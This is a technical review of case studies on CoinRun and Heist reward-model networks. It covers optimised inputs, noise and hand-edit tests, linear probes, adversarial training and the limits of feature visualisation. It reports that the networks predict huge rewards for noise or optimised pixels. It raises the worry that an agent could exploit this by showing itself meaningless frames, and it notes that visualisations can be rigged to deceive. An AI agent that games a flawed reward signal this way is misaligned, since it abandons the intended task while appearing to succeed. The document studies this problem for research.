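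The later growth of the fuzzy area is much weaker evidence. A pixel influences only the last-layer units within 5 pixels of it, and each of those units depends only on pixels within 5 pixels of itself. The gradient at a pixel therefore depends only on what the two frames contain within 10 pixels of it. If distant background has zero gradient at the start, it will stay unchanged until the altered area comes within 10 pixels. The area would then spread outwards from the sprite and coin whatever surrounded them, so the fact that it reaches a crate or a wall doesn't show that the network values crates or walls.

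Most of the increase in predicted reward came after the picture had stopped being useful. In the real transition, the prediction rose from 229 to 1,401 over the last 64 steps, an increase equal to 84% of the final score. In the edited transition, the share was 89%. The prediction there barely changed between steps 32 and 64, from 125 to 130, before rising more than ninefold. With only five snapshots per run, we can't tell what happened between them, but the picture changed in very different ways during the rise from about 10 to 50 and the rise from 229 to 1,401.

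A rough calculation suggests that the noise in the final frames contains patterns that drive the network far more strongly than a sprite touching a coin. For a predicted reward of 10, the local scores must add up to about 41,000 (ignoring the constant $b$). If that total comes from 200 positions around the point of contact, each scores about 205. A frame filled with copies of this event, with every position scoring 205, would have a predicted reward of 205. A predicted reward of 1,401 requires an average score almost seven times as high.

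By step 128, the real and edited transitions had also acquired the colours of the images made from scratch, with more yellow and pink in the observation and more cyan in the next observation. All three searches were therefore converging on similar patterns, although they began in different places and the search from scratch adjusted waves instead of pixels. This makes the late images less useful for explaining why a particular transition scored 10, because they reflect the network's extremes and retain little of the transition.

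None of these scores could be correct, because Cobbe and colleagues gave CoinRun only one reward, which is 10 for collecting the coin. The prediction for the real transition was 5 times this maximum after 8 steps and 140 times after 128. The edited transition ended at about 122 times the maximum, and the example made from scratch at about 72 times.

The harm such errors would do is harder to judge. Michaud and colleagues found that a reward model can give very different numbers from the true reward and still train a reasonable agent. In the Atari game Seaquest, for instance, their reward model relied mainly on the on-screen score. When they removed the score, the reward model's output became much noisier, but an agent trained on it still played better than chance. A prediction of 1,401 for a frame of noise would make no difference in ordinary CoinRun, which never shows such a frame, but it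 would matter if an agent could produce one.

### Moving the sprite and the coin

CoinRun centres the view on the sprite, so in an ordinary transition, changes around the sprite and coin are also changes in the middle of the picture. The real series alone can't show whether the objects or their position matters. To separate the two, Filan started from transitions in which he had moved the sprite and coin away from the centre. (He writes in the text that he moved them to the right, but in the captions and a later description of the edited images he writes that they are on the left.) A fuzzy ball appeared around the sprite and coin in their new position and grew from there.

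The network's design already made it unlikely to treat the centre differently, because it can detect position only within a few pixels of the image's edge. The edited series is still useful because it confirms that the random shifts and the optimiser don't themselves produce a blob in the middle of the frame.

The wall at the end of the level probably contributed little to this transition's score. Moving the sprite and coin left took them away from the wall, and Filan reports one ball of changes around the pair and no second patch where the wall stood. But this transition may not be typical, because its predicted reward was still 9.8 after the edit, while the 16 transitions he edited this way averaged 6.0. A transition whose score fell sharply would have been a better test of the wall's influence.

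The edited series doesn't show whether the network responds to the coin, to the sprite in a certain pose, or to the two in contact, because the sprite and coin moved together and the ball covered both. Searches from frames that contained only one of them, or both but far apart, could have narrowed this down. For example, if the fuzzy area also formed around a sprite with no coin in view, its appearance in the rewarded transitions would be little evidence that the network responds to coins. Filan reports no such searches. He also shows the optimised frames but no difference images, so readers have to judge by eye where the changes are, from one printed series of each kind.

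### Starting scores and the direction of the search

In every search the chapter reports, Filan started from a real or edited transition with a high predicted reward. These searches produced the two series in the table and, later, images that he used to retrain a network. For the retraining images, he started from the highest-scoring examples in the dataset.

Because the search started at a score of 10, it could only move to scores that the game never gives. Starting from the edited transitions could have avoided this problem. Their predictions averaged 6.0 with a standard deviation of 3.3, so some probably had middling scores. If a search from one of those had drawn something like a wall next to the coin, that would have been direct evidence that the reward network used a wrong cue.

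Filan's chapter contains only searches that raise the prediction, although lowering it from 10 to 0 would also have stayed within the game's reward range.

No study of a reward model seems to have deliberately used middling starts, though related methods search in more than one direction. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) generates starting states with a separate model, then searches for sequences of behaviour with especially high or low predicted reward. A person labels these sequences, and the labels correct the reward model. A learned model of how the environment changes keeps the sequences realistic, which Filan's searches had no way to do.

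*GANalyze* (2019) alters pictures made by an image generator to raise or lower a predicted property, such as how memorable they are. The changes suggested visible causes, including the size of the main object, and experiments with people confirmed that they affected what people remembered. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) changes behaviour rather than pixels. It replaces part of an agent's recorded play with an alternative from the same state and compares the average predicted rewards. None of these studies tests whether a middling start would have given clearer pictures for CoinRun, so that advantage is a reasonable but untested expectation.

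### Filan's interpretation

Filan draws three cautious conclusions about what drives the predictions, and adds that much about the network remains a mystery. One is that the network doesn't rely on an extremely simple property of the pixels. The tests with plain colours and shuffled pixels support this, but they exclude only the two properties he tested. The network could still rely on small, specific arrangements of pixels, and *Understanding RL Vision* proposes that networks can solve CoinRun by picking out such arrangements.

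He also concludes from the matching shapes in the images made from scratch that the predicted reward rises when the same objects appear in the same place in both frames. But the shapes may match simply because of how the network processes the frames. If it processes them together, each local score depends on the same patch of both, so raising that score changes both frames in the same location. One could test his conclusion by shifting one frame of an optimised pair by several pixels and measuring how far the predicted reward falls.

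The best-supported conclusion is that the region around the sprite and coin matters. Both series began there, and when the sprite and coin were moved, the changes moved with them. This result is modest because anyone who knew the rules of CoinRun would have guessed that region before running the search, and the pictures don't show what the network detects there.

Filan thinks the clearest lesson is that the networks have not quite learned the intended reward, because they predict rewards that are much too high for some inputs. A predicted reward of 1,401 is wrong whatever the frames contain, so this conclusion doesn't depend on interpreting the images. The late images looked random, which also gave him the idea of testing the networks on frames of pure noise.

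## Did other tests confirm what the optimised examples suggested?

After the searches, Filan gave the networks frames of random noise, edited real transitions by hand, and looked for the distance between sprite and coin in the hidden layers. He also retrained one network on its own optimised examples. These tests confirmed that the area around the sprite and coin matters, and that the networks predict large rewards for meaningless images. But they contradicted the most natural reading of the pictures, that the network had learned to recognise a sprite reaching a coin.

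### Random noise

To make a noise frame, Filan drew each colour value from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 1, then clipped it to the range from 0 to 1. Clipping sets about 62% of the values to 0 or 1. One version of the test used different noise images for the observation and the next observation. The other used the same image for both, so a large change between frames could not cause a high prediction.

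| Network | Two different noise images | The same noise image twice |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, 15 epochs | 7.3 ± 6.3 | 9.9 ± 6.2 |
| CoinRun, 40 epochs | 40.1 ± 15.5 | 70.5 ± 19.4 |
| Heist | 85.2 ± 25.2 | 3.0 ± 3.7 |

The figures are means and standard deviations over 100 random images and all the actions. The correct reward is 0, because noise contains neither a coin nor a diamond. The 15-epoch network, given the same noise twice, predicted about as much reward as it does when the sprite reaches the coin. The 40-epoch network had a lower test loss, but its errors on noise were five to seven times larger. With only one network of each kind, we can't tell whether the longer training caused the larger errors.

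The networks can easily make this kind of error because they average local scores over the whole frame. A weak response to noise, repeated at every position, can match a strong response at the few positions around the coin.

Other networks often behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports that predictions tend to drift towards a constant as inputs become less like the training data. The constant is often close to the best guess the network could make without seeing the input. For a network trained on squared error, that guess is the average training reward, about 0.09 for CoinRun.

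One of Kang and colleagues' experiments used a network that predicted the reward for naming the object in a photograph (1 for the right name, −4 for a wrong one) or for declining to answer (0). As they added noise to photographs of cars, the predictions moved towards the average rewards, which were −3.5 for each name and 0 for declining. They think this happens because hidden activity falls, so the constants built into the layers determine most of the output. In Filan's networks, noise probably produced strong hidden activity instead. Kang and colleagues also found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, and can't yet fully explain when the pattern holds.

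In the noise test, plain noise scored about the same as the shuffled versions of the images made from scratch, so shuffling seems to have removed nearly everything the search had added. But the optimised transition that ended at 1,401 scored over a hundred times as much as plain noise, so its random-looking pixels must contain patterns that plain noise lacks.

The test also gives mixed evidence on Filan's suggestion that predicted reward rises when the same objects appear in the same place in both frames. The 40-epoch network predicted much higher reward for identical noise frames than for different ones. For the 15-epoch network, which produced the images behind the suggestion, the gap was small compared with the spread. The Heist network predicted higher reward for different frames and almost none for identical ones.

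### Hand-edited transitions

Noise looks very different from anything in the game. For a more natural test, Filan took 16 transitions in which the sprite reached the coin and the networks predicted a reward of about 10, and made two altered copies of each in an image editor. In one copy, he moved the sprite and coin to the left. In the other, he put the coin above the sprite and had the sprite jump up to it. The sprite still reaches the coin in every copy, so he counts 10 as the correct reward.

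| Edit | Correct reward | 15 epochs | 40 epochs | Retrained on optimised examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 9.7 ± 1.3 | 9.7 ± 0.6 | 8.9 ± 2.3 |
| Sprite and coin moved left | 10 | 6.0 ± 3.3 | 7.6 ± 2.6 | 4.6 ± 3.4 |
| Coin above the jumping sprite | 10 | 0.15 ± 0.51 | 0.3 ± 1.1 | 0.03 ± 0.1 |

The move to the left tested both whether the networks depend on distance from the wall and whether they depend on position in the image. The networks can hardly detect position, so the fall in the average prediction probably comes from the changed surroundings or from traces left by the editing. This weakens the impression from the single optimised series that the wall contributes little.

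Putting the coin above the sprite had a much larger effect. The networks almost always predicted no reward, even though both objects were in the frame and the sprite reached the coin. Filan suggests that the networks may be too sensitive to how the two objects are arranged, how close the coin is to the ground, or the sprite's unusual height in the frame. The last is the least likely, since changing the sprite's height in the middle of the image leaves most local patches the same. In the training data the coin sits at the end of the level, and the networks may have learned what the usual approach to it looks like.

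This result supports the impression that the area around the sprite and coin matters, because rearranging that area removed the whole prediction. The fuzzy ball in the optimised examples covered both objects and marked the right part of the frame, but nobody could have told from it that the network would ignore a coin above the sprite.

The networks' errors on noise and on edited frames also had different causes, or at least different remedies. The 40-epoch network did better than the 15-epoch network on frames with moved objects but far worse on noise, so which network ranked higher depended on the test.

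Before making these edits, Filan had tried a wider range on a smaller network that took a single observation and the action as input. The correct reward is 0 for several of them: replacing the coin with an enemy, removing the coin, removing the sprite, and removing the coin while painting large parts of the background in its colours. In other images he kept the coin and painted the background around it, added many more coins, showed the coin landing on the sprite, or continued the platform to the right of the coin, where the wall would have been.

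Most of these edits did not get the smaller network to give a reward. That is mildly encouraging, because a network that gives no reward when either the coin or the sprite is missing must depend on both, and one that gives no reward for a painted background must respond to more than the coin's colours. But Filan gives no scores for these edits and doesn't report trying them on the two main CoinRun networks, so they don't show what the fuzzy ball in the optimised examples represented.

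### Looking for distance in the hidden layers

A network that calculated the distance from the sprite to the coin, and predicted 10 whenever that distance was close to zero, would have handled all the edited transitions correctly. Filan concludes that his networks either don't represent this distance or don't use it properly. He trained linear probes to find out which.

A linear probe is a simple predictor that takes a network's internal activity as its input and estimates some property of the original image. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare probes to thermometers placed at different points in a network. Training a probe leaves the network unchanged. The original probes were classifiers, but the same method works for a number such as a distance. Filan's probes had the form

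$$\hat d = c + \sum_k w_k\,\bar h_k$$

where $\bar h_k$ is the activity of filter $k$ in the chosen layer, averaged over the whole frame, and training sets the constant $c$ and the weights $w_k$. Alain and Bengio suggest averaging of this kind for layers with too many values to handle. It reduces the 1.6 million values in the largest layers here to 384.

Filan used 895,489 CoinRun transitions and held back 10% for testing. He trained probes for the distance, and also for its square and the inverse of each, in case the network represented one of those instead. He compared each probe with always guessing the average and with a probe on a network with random weights.

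The random network is an important comparison because even untrained layers can make a property easier to read. In Alain and Bengio's example with handwritten digits, passing the images through untrained layers cut a probe's error from 8% to 2%. For the Heist network, guessing the average distance to the diamond gave a loss of 8.5. The best probe on the trained network had a loss of 5.3, only slightly better than the 5.7 reached by a probe on a random network.

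For CoinRun, the probes for plain distance had these test losses (mean squared errors):

| Hidden layer | 15 epochs, all data | 15 epochs, coin within 6 units | 40 epochs, all data | 40 epochs, coin within 6 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing the average | 17.2 | 1.83 | 17.2 | 1.83 |
| Second | 15.4 | 1.64 | 14.7 | 1.42 |
| Third | 11.4 | 0.86 | 11.6 | 0.88 |
| Fourth | 17.7 | 1.63 | 16.8 | 1.37 |
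| Fifth (last) | 17.1 | 1.82 | 17.1 | 1.83 |

Probes on random networks did about as badly as guessing the average, so the third layer of the trained networks does contain some information related to distance. The last layer, which determines the predicted reward, contains almost none that a probe could use. Even the third layer gives only a rough estimate, with a typical error of about 0.93 units when the coin was within 6 units, compared with 1.35 for guessing.

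The columns for nearby coins are more reliable. The coin is often off the screen, so for the full dataset Filan capped the distance at 18.4, which he says is the largest distance at which the coin could be visible. But he also describes the transitions with a distance below 6 as the ones in which the coin was visible. If the lower figure is right, many of the probes' targets were distances to coins outside the frame, which no network could have measured.

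Some of the other results are failures of the probes. For the squared distance, the probe on the last layer of the 40-epoch network had a loss of 54,000, compared with 11,200 for guessing the average. A linear probe can always match the average guess by setting its weights to zero, so a loss almost five times as high means that the probe's training went wrong and the result isn't evidence about the network.

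More generally, a poor probe result is weak evidence that a network lacks a property. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting test questions in a language model's training data, summarises the accepted view that a negative result shows only that a linear probe can't read the property at the chosen point. Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that a successful probe can find information the network never uses, because the probe's training ignores the network's own task. He cites an experiment in which probes recovered a property of sentences that was useless for the task the network had learned. So the rough distance in the third CoinRun layer may have no effect on the predicted reward.

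The design of Filan's networks and probes also made the coin's distance from the sprite very hard to find. Each activation in the third layer depends on a patch of 7 by 7 pixels. If the frame extends about 6 units on each side of the sprite, that patch is less than 2 units across, and a coin 4 units away never shares a patch with the sprite. The probe averages over the frame, which discards the position of each patch, so moving the coin from 3 units away to 5 moves the local response without changing the average.

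The probes must therefore have relied mostly on things that vary with distance. The end wall is a likely candidate, because more of it comes into view as the sprite approaches the coin, and an average over the frame measures how much of it is visible. This would explain how a probe could do better than guessing even if no unit in the network compares the two objects' positions. It would also fit the Heist results for horizontal and vertical distance, where the best probes reduced the loss only from 25.4 to 23.2 and from 23.9 to 22.0, respectively.

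Filan connects his findings to a known weakness of convolutional networks. Liu, Lehman and colleagues (2018), in *An intriguing failing of convolutional neural networks and the CoordConv solution*, trained networks to report the coordinates of a single white pixel. One network was accurate to within half a pixel on average when the test positions were scattered among the training positions, but it failed completely when they came from a quarter of the image where the white pixel had never appeared in training. A much smaller network succeeded on both tests after Liu and colleagues added two input channels giving each pixel's row and column. Nobody seems to have tried this change on a CoinRun reward model.

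The probes don't show whether the networks detect contact between the sprite and the coin, on which CoinRun's reward depends. A network can detect contact from a small patch of the image without measuring longer distances. A probe for whether the sprite is touching the coin, tested on both ordinary and rearranged transitions, would have addressed the question raised by the optimised examples more directly.

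### Dots and distances

Filan worried that he had dismissed the networks too quickly. A network could predict reward perfectly by computing some unusual function that always increases with distance and comparing it with a threshold, even if a probe for distance itself did badly. He therefore made an artificial task in which the useful intermediate quantities were obvious.

Each image in this task is a white unit square containing two red, two blue and two green circles of radius 0.05, placed at random. The label is the distance between the centres of two circles of the same colour, averaged over the three colours. It has a mean of 0.469 and a standard deviation of 0.129. Filan trained two networks to predict the label, which reached test losses of 0.0052 and 0.0055, compared with 0.0166 for guessing the mean. He trained a third network to predict only whether the label was below a cutoff.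 He chose the cutoff so that 0.93% of images fell below it, the same as the share of rewarded transitions in CoinRun.

He then probed all three networks for the three separate distances. Guessing had a loss of 0.0498, and probes on random networks did no better. On the trained networks, the losses generally fell from layer to layer, reaching 0.0236 to 0.0255 in the last hidden layer.

Filan fairly calls this representation imprecise, but two calculations make it look better. If the last layer encoded only the average of the three distances, even perfectly, a probe could reduce the loss only to two thirds of 0.0498, or 0.033. The probes did clearly better than that, so the last layer contains information about the separate distances. And if a network estimated each distance separately, with independent errors, a loss of 0.0052 for the average would correspond to a loss of about 0.0156 per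 distance. Much of the probes' remaining error may therefore come from the networks' own inaccuracy, as Filan also suggests.

This makes it less likely that the CoinRun result comes from a general weakness of linear probes. When the label depended directly on distance, the probes recovered the distances, most clearly just before the output. In CoinRun, the best result was in the third layer and disappeared by the fifth. The rarity of rewards doesn't explain the difference either, because probes worked as well on the network trained on the rare class as on the other two. The comparison isn't exact, though, because distances would be much easier to measure in networks whose units each cover a larger share of the image, and Filan doesn't give the image size or layer sizes for the dots networks.

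### Training on the optimised examples

Filan also tried to repair a CoinRun network by adversarial training, a method developed mainly to make image classifiers harder to fool. He repeatedly optimised inputs for high predicted reward, labelled them 0, and added them to the training data, assuming that the optimised frames no longer contained a sprite reaching a coin.

Most attempts failed to reach a low loss. Squared error may be partly responsible, because its gradient grows with the size of the mistake. For an example with the label 0, a prediction of 100 produces a gradient ten times as large as a prediction of 10 would, so a few adversarial examples can outweigh the ordinary ones in a batch and make the network lose what it has learned. Filan tried the Huber loss, which limits the gradient from large errors, but his preliminary attempts didn't work either.

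One run succeeded, lasting 10 epochs. From epoch 5 onwards, he added new adversarial examples in each epoch, equal to 0.1% of the training data, or about 900. To make them, he took the transitions with the highest predicted reward and applied 16 steps of optimisation. He also capped the size of the gradients at the 99th percentile of gradient sizes in the epoch before he first added adversarial examples. The test loss was 0.109, more than twice that of the 15-epoch network.

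The retrained network almost always predicted about 0 for random noise. It had also learned the adversarial examples it was trained on, with a loss of 0.0035 on the first set and 1.55 on the last. But on new adversarial examples made at the end of training, its mean squared error was 436, or a typical prediction of about 21. The same procedure produces predictions of about 100 on the 15-epoch network, so the retraining reduced the problem but did not remove it.

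The new optimised frames also looked more meaningful. Some had yellow pixels where the coin had been and a bluish-white smudge. Filan says they look like a smeared-out sprite landing on a coin. If we judged a reward model only by its optimised examples, this would look like clear progress towards the intended reward.

The other tests don't support that judgement, because the retrained network handled real changes to the game no better than before, even though the pictures improved. It gave the moved objects an average of 4.6, lower than either of the other networks did, and gave a coin above the sprite an average of 0.03. The best probe for nearby coins had a loss of 1.22, compared with 0.86 before. Filan notes that the network's higher training loss could explain these results.

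The labels may have contributed to the problem. Every adversarial example began as a transition with a high predicted reward, and nearly all of those show the sprite reaching the coin. If that event was still recognisable after 16 steps, as it seems to be in the late pictures, then the correct label was arguably 10 and the training penalised a correct prediction. The slightly lower average for unedited transitions, 8.9 instead of 9.7, fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), which applies a similar idea to text, reduces the risk of wrong labels by favouring responses that a second reward model scores very low, since these are more likely to be bad.

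### Filan's conclusion about the networks

Filan concludes that networks with a low test loss still represented the relevant features poorly and badly mispredicted rewards out of distribution. The evidence for the mispredictions is strong because anyone can compare the rules of the game with the predicted rewards of 70.5 for noise and 0.15 for a sprite that has reached the coin. The evidence for poor representation is weaker because it rests on probes that could hardly have measured distance in these networks.

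The interpretability tools helped him find a rough correlate of distance and led him to the noise test, which exposed the largest errors on inputs that nobody had optimised. But he still had no solid understanding of how the networks work. He takes this as a sign that the tools rest on a wrong assumption, that networks represent comprehensible features as linear combinations of their hidden activity.

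That is a large conclusion to draw from a few networks and one main feature. Filan himself cites work on the chess program AlphaZero in which linear probes found features such as whether the player to move is in check. *Understanding RL Vision* also found directions in a CoinRun network's activity that matched coins and buzzsaws. A simpler explanation is that the reward networks learned a few local pictures of the usual way to reach a coin. These could be comprehensible features, but a probe for distance would miss them.

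Whichever explanation is correct, Filan worries that an agent rewarded by one of these networks might find a way to show itself random pixels and do that instead of anything useful. The networks made their errors even though they had learned from the game's true reward and from varied levels. He describes the chapter as a set of case studies and calls for similar work on reward models trained from human or AI feedback, where he expects it to be harder to list the relevant features and rule each one out.

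## Why can a changed region mislead about what the model values?

The search measures how the predicted reward responds to small changes in one starting example, and then in images less and less like the training data. This is not enough to show that the model values coins, though someone who sees a difference image with a bright coin will probably conclude that it does. In Filan's optimised examples, a fuzzy ball covered the sprite and the coin, but it did not show that his networks would predict almost no reward for a coin above the sprite.

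### Large changes and large contributions

Under plain gradient ascent, a pixel changes more when the predicted reward is more sensitive to it. But because regions differ in size, the size of a pixel's change doesn't show how much of the rise in predicted reward came from the region around it.

Suppose a reward model is a weighted sum of pixel brightnesses. Each of 16 coin pixels has a weight of 2, and each of 4,000 background pixels has a weight of 0.1. One gradient step with step size $\eta$ changes each coin pixel by $2\eta$ and each background pixel by $0.1\eta$, a twentieth as much. The rise in predicted reward is the sum of each weight times each change:

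$$\Delta R = 16 \times 2 \times 2\eta \;+\; 4000 \times 0.1 \times 0.1\eta = 64\eta + 40\eta = 104\eta$$

The background therefore supplies 40/104 of the gain, or 38%. If each coin pixel brightened by 40 levels out of 255, each background pixel would brighten by 2, and a reader would see a brighter coin on a background that looked unchanged.

The background's share of the original score is different again. If every pixel starts at a brightness of 0.5, the background accounts for most of the prediction:

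| Quantity | Coin (16 pixels) | Background (4,000 pixels) | Background's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in each pixel after one step | $2\eta$ | $0.1\eta$ | |
| Rise in predicted reward | $64\eta$ | $40\eta$ | 38% |
| Score before the search, compared with a black frame | 16 | 200 | 93% |

Each region's contribution to the rise in reward can be calculated during the search with little extra computation. At each step, each pixel's gradient is multiplied by the pixel's change, and the results are summed within each region. If the steps are small, the totals for all regions over all steps add up to roughly the whole rise. Filan's pictures are less likely to lead to this mistake because Adam would have made a faint but steady background gradient visible.

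Attribution methods such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP divide up the original score. They are complete, meaning that their shares add up to the difference between the model's output and its output for a baseline, such as a black image. They are also linear, meaning that if one model is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sum of theirs. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that for model classes as rich as neural networks, any complete and linear method can fail to beat random guessing about how a model behaves.

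Suppose a reward model's only input is the brightness of a coin, and it predicts a reward of 0 when the coin is black and 10 when its brightness is 0.5. A complete attribution method must assign all 10 to the coin. It would do so whether the reward rose to 20 at a brightness of 0.6 or fell back to 0, so the attribution doesn't show whether a brighter coin would get a higher reward. The gradient does show this for very small changes in brightness, but not for larger ones. Bilodeau and his co-authors recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly on relevant inputs.

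*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that Bilodeau and colleagues' result depends on complicated functions, and proves that attribution to separate features fails even for simple functions with one group of correlated features. It proposes scoring groups of features instead. For example, a reward model might predict 10 when the sprite and coin are both present and 0 otherwise. Giving each object 5 wrongly suggests that a coin alone is worth 5, and giving each 10 makes the total 20. A single score of 10 for the pair describes the model correctly.

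### Faint changes across the whole frame

The same weighted sum shows how a search can raise the predicted reward without drawing anything. Brighten every pixel by 0.01, which is less than 3 levels out of 255. The prediction rises by

$$0.01 \times (16 \times 2 + 4000 \times 0.1) = 4.32$$

That is nearly half the reward for reaching the coin, and the coin's pixels account for only 0.32 of it. A direction like this, which changes the output a lot but leaves the picture looking the same, is called an adversarial direction. Networks with thousands of inputs can have many of them.

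Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) demonstrated the problem in image classifiers in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*. They changed the pixels of one photograph until the activity it produced in the last hidden layer nearly matched the activity for an unrelated photograph. To a person, the altered photograph still looked almost identical to the original.

They then tried robust training, which uses an inner search to find the small change to each training image that increases the network's error most. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the changed image. For a reward model with squared error, the objective would be

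$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon}\bigl(R_\theta(x+\delta) - r\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $\delta$ is the change to the input and $\varepsilon$ is its largest permitted size.

Engstrom and colleagues then optimised images to increase single components of the last hidden layer, with no regulariser. In ordinary networks, the results tended to look meaningless and often resembled the starting image. In robustly trained networks, the same search produced recognisable features. Each component gave the same kind of feature whether the search began from a photograph or from noise, and that feature also appeared in the test images that activated the component most. The improvement held for changes far larger than the small ones used in training.

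Robust training is the most promising response to adversarial patterns, but it has drawbacks. It produces a different network, so its pictures can't explain an existing reward model. It also slightly lowers accuracy in image classifiers. And it assumes that a small change never alters the correct answer, which is doubtful when the important object is tiny. In a CoinRun frame, changing all 12,288 colour values by 0.03 gives a distance of about 3.3 (the square root of the summed squared changes). Changing only the 48 colour values of a 16-pixel coin by 0.5 gives about 3.5, and might be enough to erase the coin. A limit that allows the faint change to the whole frame could therefore come close to allowing the coin's removal, after which the frame should no longer earn the reward of 10.

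Filan's adversarial training improved the pictures but not the predictions for his hand-edited images. Unlike robust training, which limits the change and keeps the original label, it set no distance limit and changed the label to 0.

Regularisers deal with adversarial patterns without retraining, but strong ones can bring back the accidental correlations that optimisation was meant to remove. *Feature Visualization* arranges regularisers on a spectrum from none at all to real dataset images, which look natural but contain every accidental correlation in the data. Learned priors, such as an image generator trained on similar pictures, are close to the dataset end and confine the search to realistic images. A generator trained on ordinary CoinRun levels would probably draw an end wall beside the coin even if the reward model ignored walls, and the picture wouldn't show whether the wall came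 from the generator or the reward model.

### Do optimised images describe ordinary behaviour?

An optimised image can contain recognisable objects and still activate the network differently from real images of those objects. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested this in the image classifier Inception-V1. At every layer, they compared the activity for images optimised for a class with the activity for real images of that class. On their similarity scale, two real images of the same class score 1 on average, and two real images of different classes score 0.

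The optimised images' similarity scores stayed close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. In many of the layers before that rise, a picture optimised for "cat" resembled real cats no more than photographs of flowers or pizza did. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these visualisations don't explain how the network processes natural images.

Their test used images optimised from noise. A similar comparison in *Feature Accentuation* gave much better results when the search started from a real image and used a suitable penalty. The criticism is therefore weaker for the early steps of a search from a real frame, but still serious for Filan's later images, which had come to resemble those he made from scratch.

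Geirhos and colleagues also showed that a developer can falsify the images that feature visualisation produces. They added a small classifier to a network. The classifier distinguished these images from natural ones with 99.49% accuracy, and its output switched between two units. In one example, the combined unit responded to feathers in photographs, but searches to maximise it produced a doughnut. Doing this for every unit in the last layer reduced the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

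That switch works because a search from noise never produces images that look like photographs. A search from a real CoinRun frame would start on the normal route, so the same trick would fail at first. Geirhos and colleagues' other method is more worrying for reward models. It adds units that activate only when the layer responds more strongly than it does to any natural image. They used it to make the pictures for all 512 units in one layer nearly identical, with no loss of accuracy. A search that raises predicted reward beyond the normal range, as Filan's did from its first steps, could activate such units even though it began with a real frame.

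Even without deception, the images that maximise and minimise a function reveal little about the values in between. Consider two reward models that depend on the brightness of the coin, $c$, and the background, $b$, each between 0 and 1:

$$R_1 = 9c + b, \qquad R_2 = c + 9b$$

Both models give 0 to a completely dark frame and 10 to a completely bright one, so searching for the lowest- and highest-scoring frames returns the same two images for both. But one model gives 9 to a frame with a bright coin and a dark background, and the other gives it 1. Geirhos and colleagues proved a general version of this result. If we know only a neural network's maximum and minimum outputs and the images that produce them, no rule for predicting its other outputs can guarantee a smaller worst-case error than always guessing the midpoint between the two.

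The theorem assumes that the reader has only those two images, but the first step of a search shows the slopes at the starting example, which would distinguish $R_1$ from $R_2$. In a deep network, though, those slopes are informative only for images very close to that example. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to explore possibilities and other methods to confirm them.

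People can still learn something from optimised images. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) asked ten participants to predict which of two photographs would strongly activate a part of Inception-V1. Participants chose correctly 82% of the time with optimised images as a guide, where guessing would give 50%. With real photographs that strongly activated the same part, they chose correctly 92% of the time and gave their correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster.

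The gap was wider in a second experiment, where 23 participants scored 72% with optimised images and 91% with real ones. Experts did no better than lay people. Both experiments used photographs that produced the network's strongest and weakest responses, so Borowski and colleagues treat their figures as an estimate of the best people could do. Participants also did better when they saw images that activated the network least, which is a reason to optimise examples to lower the predicted reward as well as to raise it.

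Every study of optimised examples should therefore include real frames with high predicted rewards as a comparison, since they are easy to find. But Borowski and colleagues tested predictions about ordinary photographs, where the correlations of the training data still hold. On ordinary CoinRun levels, people could correctly predict a reward model's output without knowing whether it relied on the coin or the wall. Optimised images might have an advantage on frames where the coin and the wall are separated, but Borowski and colleagues did not test cases like these.

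### Objects missing from the starting frame

A search can also miss something that the model values. Suppose a reward model responds to a gem as well as to a coin. Its gem detector counts how many of 16 pixels match the gem, $m$, and outputs

$$u = \max(0,\; m - 8)$$

In a patch of empty sky, no pixels match, and $u$ stays at 0 until more than eight do. A small change to the sky therefore has no effect on the score. The gradient is zero, so the search never begins to draw a gem, even though a complete gem would raise the predicted reward. When the search leaves a region unchanged, something that could appear there might still affect the predicted reward.

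Starting from many frames, including some that show objects thought to be irrelevant, can help correct a misleading result from a single frame. *Feature Visualization* describes a similar case. A single optimised image for one unit showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. When the search had to produce several different images, some had no eyes and one had upward curves. The unit mainly responded to fur texture, and the real images that activated it included a spoon with a similar texture and colour.

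Using several starting frames also helps with choosing the step size and stopping point. A change is less likely to be an accident of one run if it appears from many starting frames, at several step sizes and after different numbers of steps. Filan's 128-step images would fail this comparison because noise had replaced most of the original scene. But if every frame that contains a coin also contains the end wall, agreement between runs can't establish whether the model values the coin or the wall.

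### A coin-shaped region and the idea of a coin

When the pixels of a coin change, the network may be responding to its colour, its outline, its place on the ground or the sprite beside it. The study of a network trained to play CoinRun found that such cues can cause mistakes. In one case, the network's estimate of its chance of success jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step. The researchers traced the jump to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, that the network had mistaken for a coin. In another frame, the estimate fell from 94% to 85% because the network mistook the crouching grey-blue sprite for a buzzsaw.

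A yellowish curve beside a wall was enough to produce the model's response. Optimising an ordinary frame would not have exposed this first error, because the search would presumably have altered the coin, and most people would have concluded that the model was responding to coins.

The same hidden activity can also mean different things in different places. One direction in that network's activity responded strongly to coins and to a white square in the top left corner, which in that version of the game shows that the sprite is moving right at full speed. Averaging the response over the frame, or looking only at the right-hand side, would hide this.

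Real examples can also mislead. For another direction, all the patches with the strongest responses showed buzzsaws, although the direction often responded to platforms without buzzsaws. The strongest examples overrepresent anything that adds even a little to the response.

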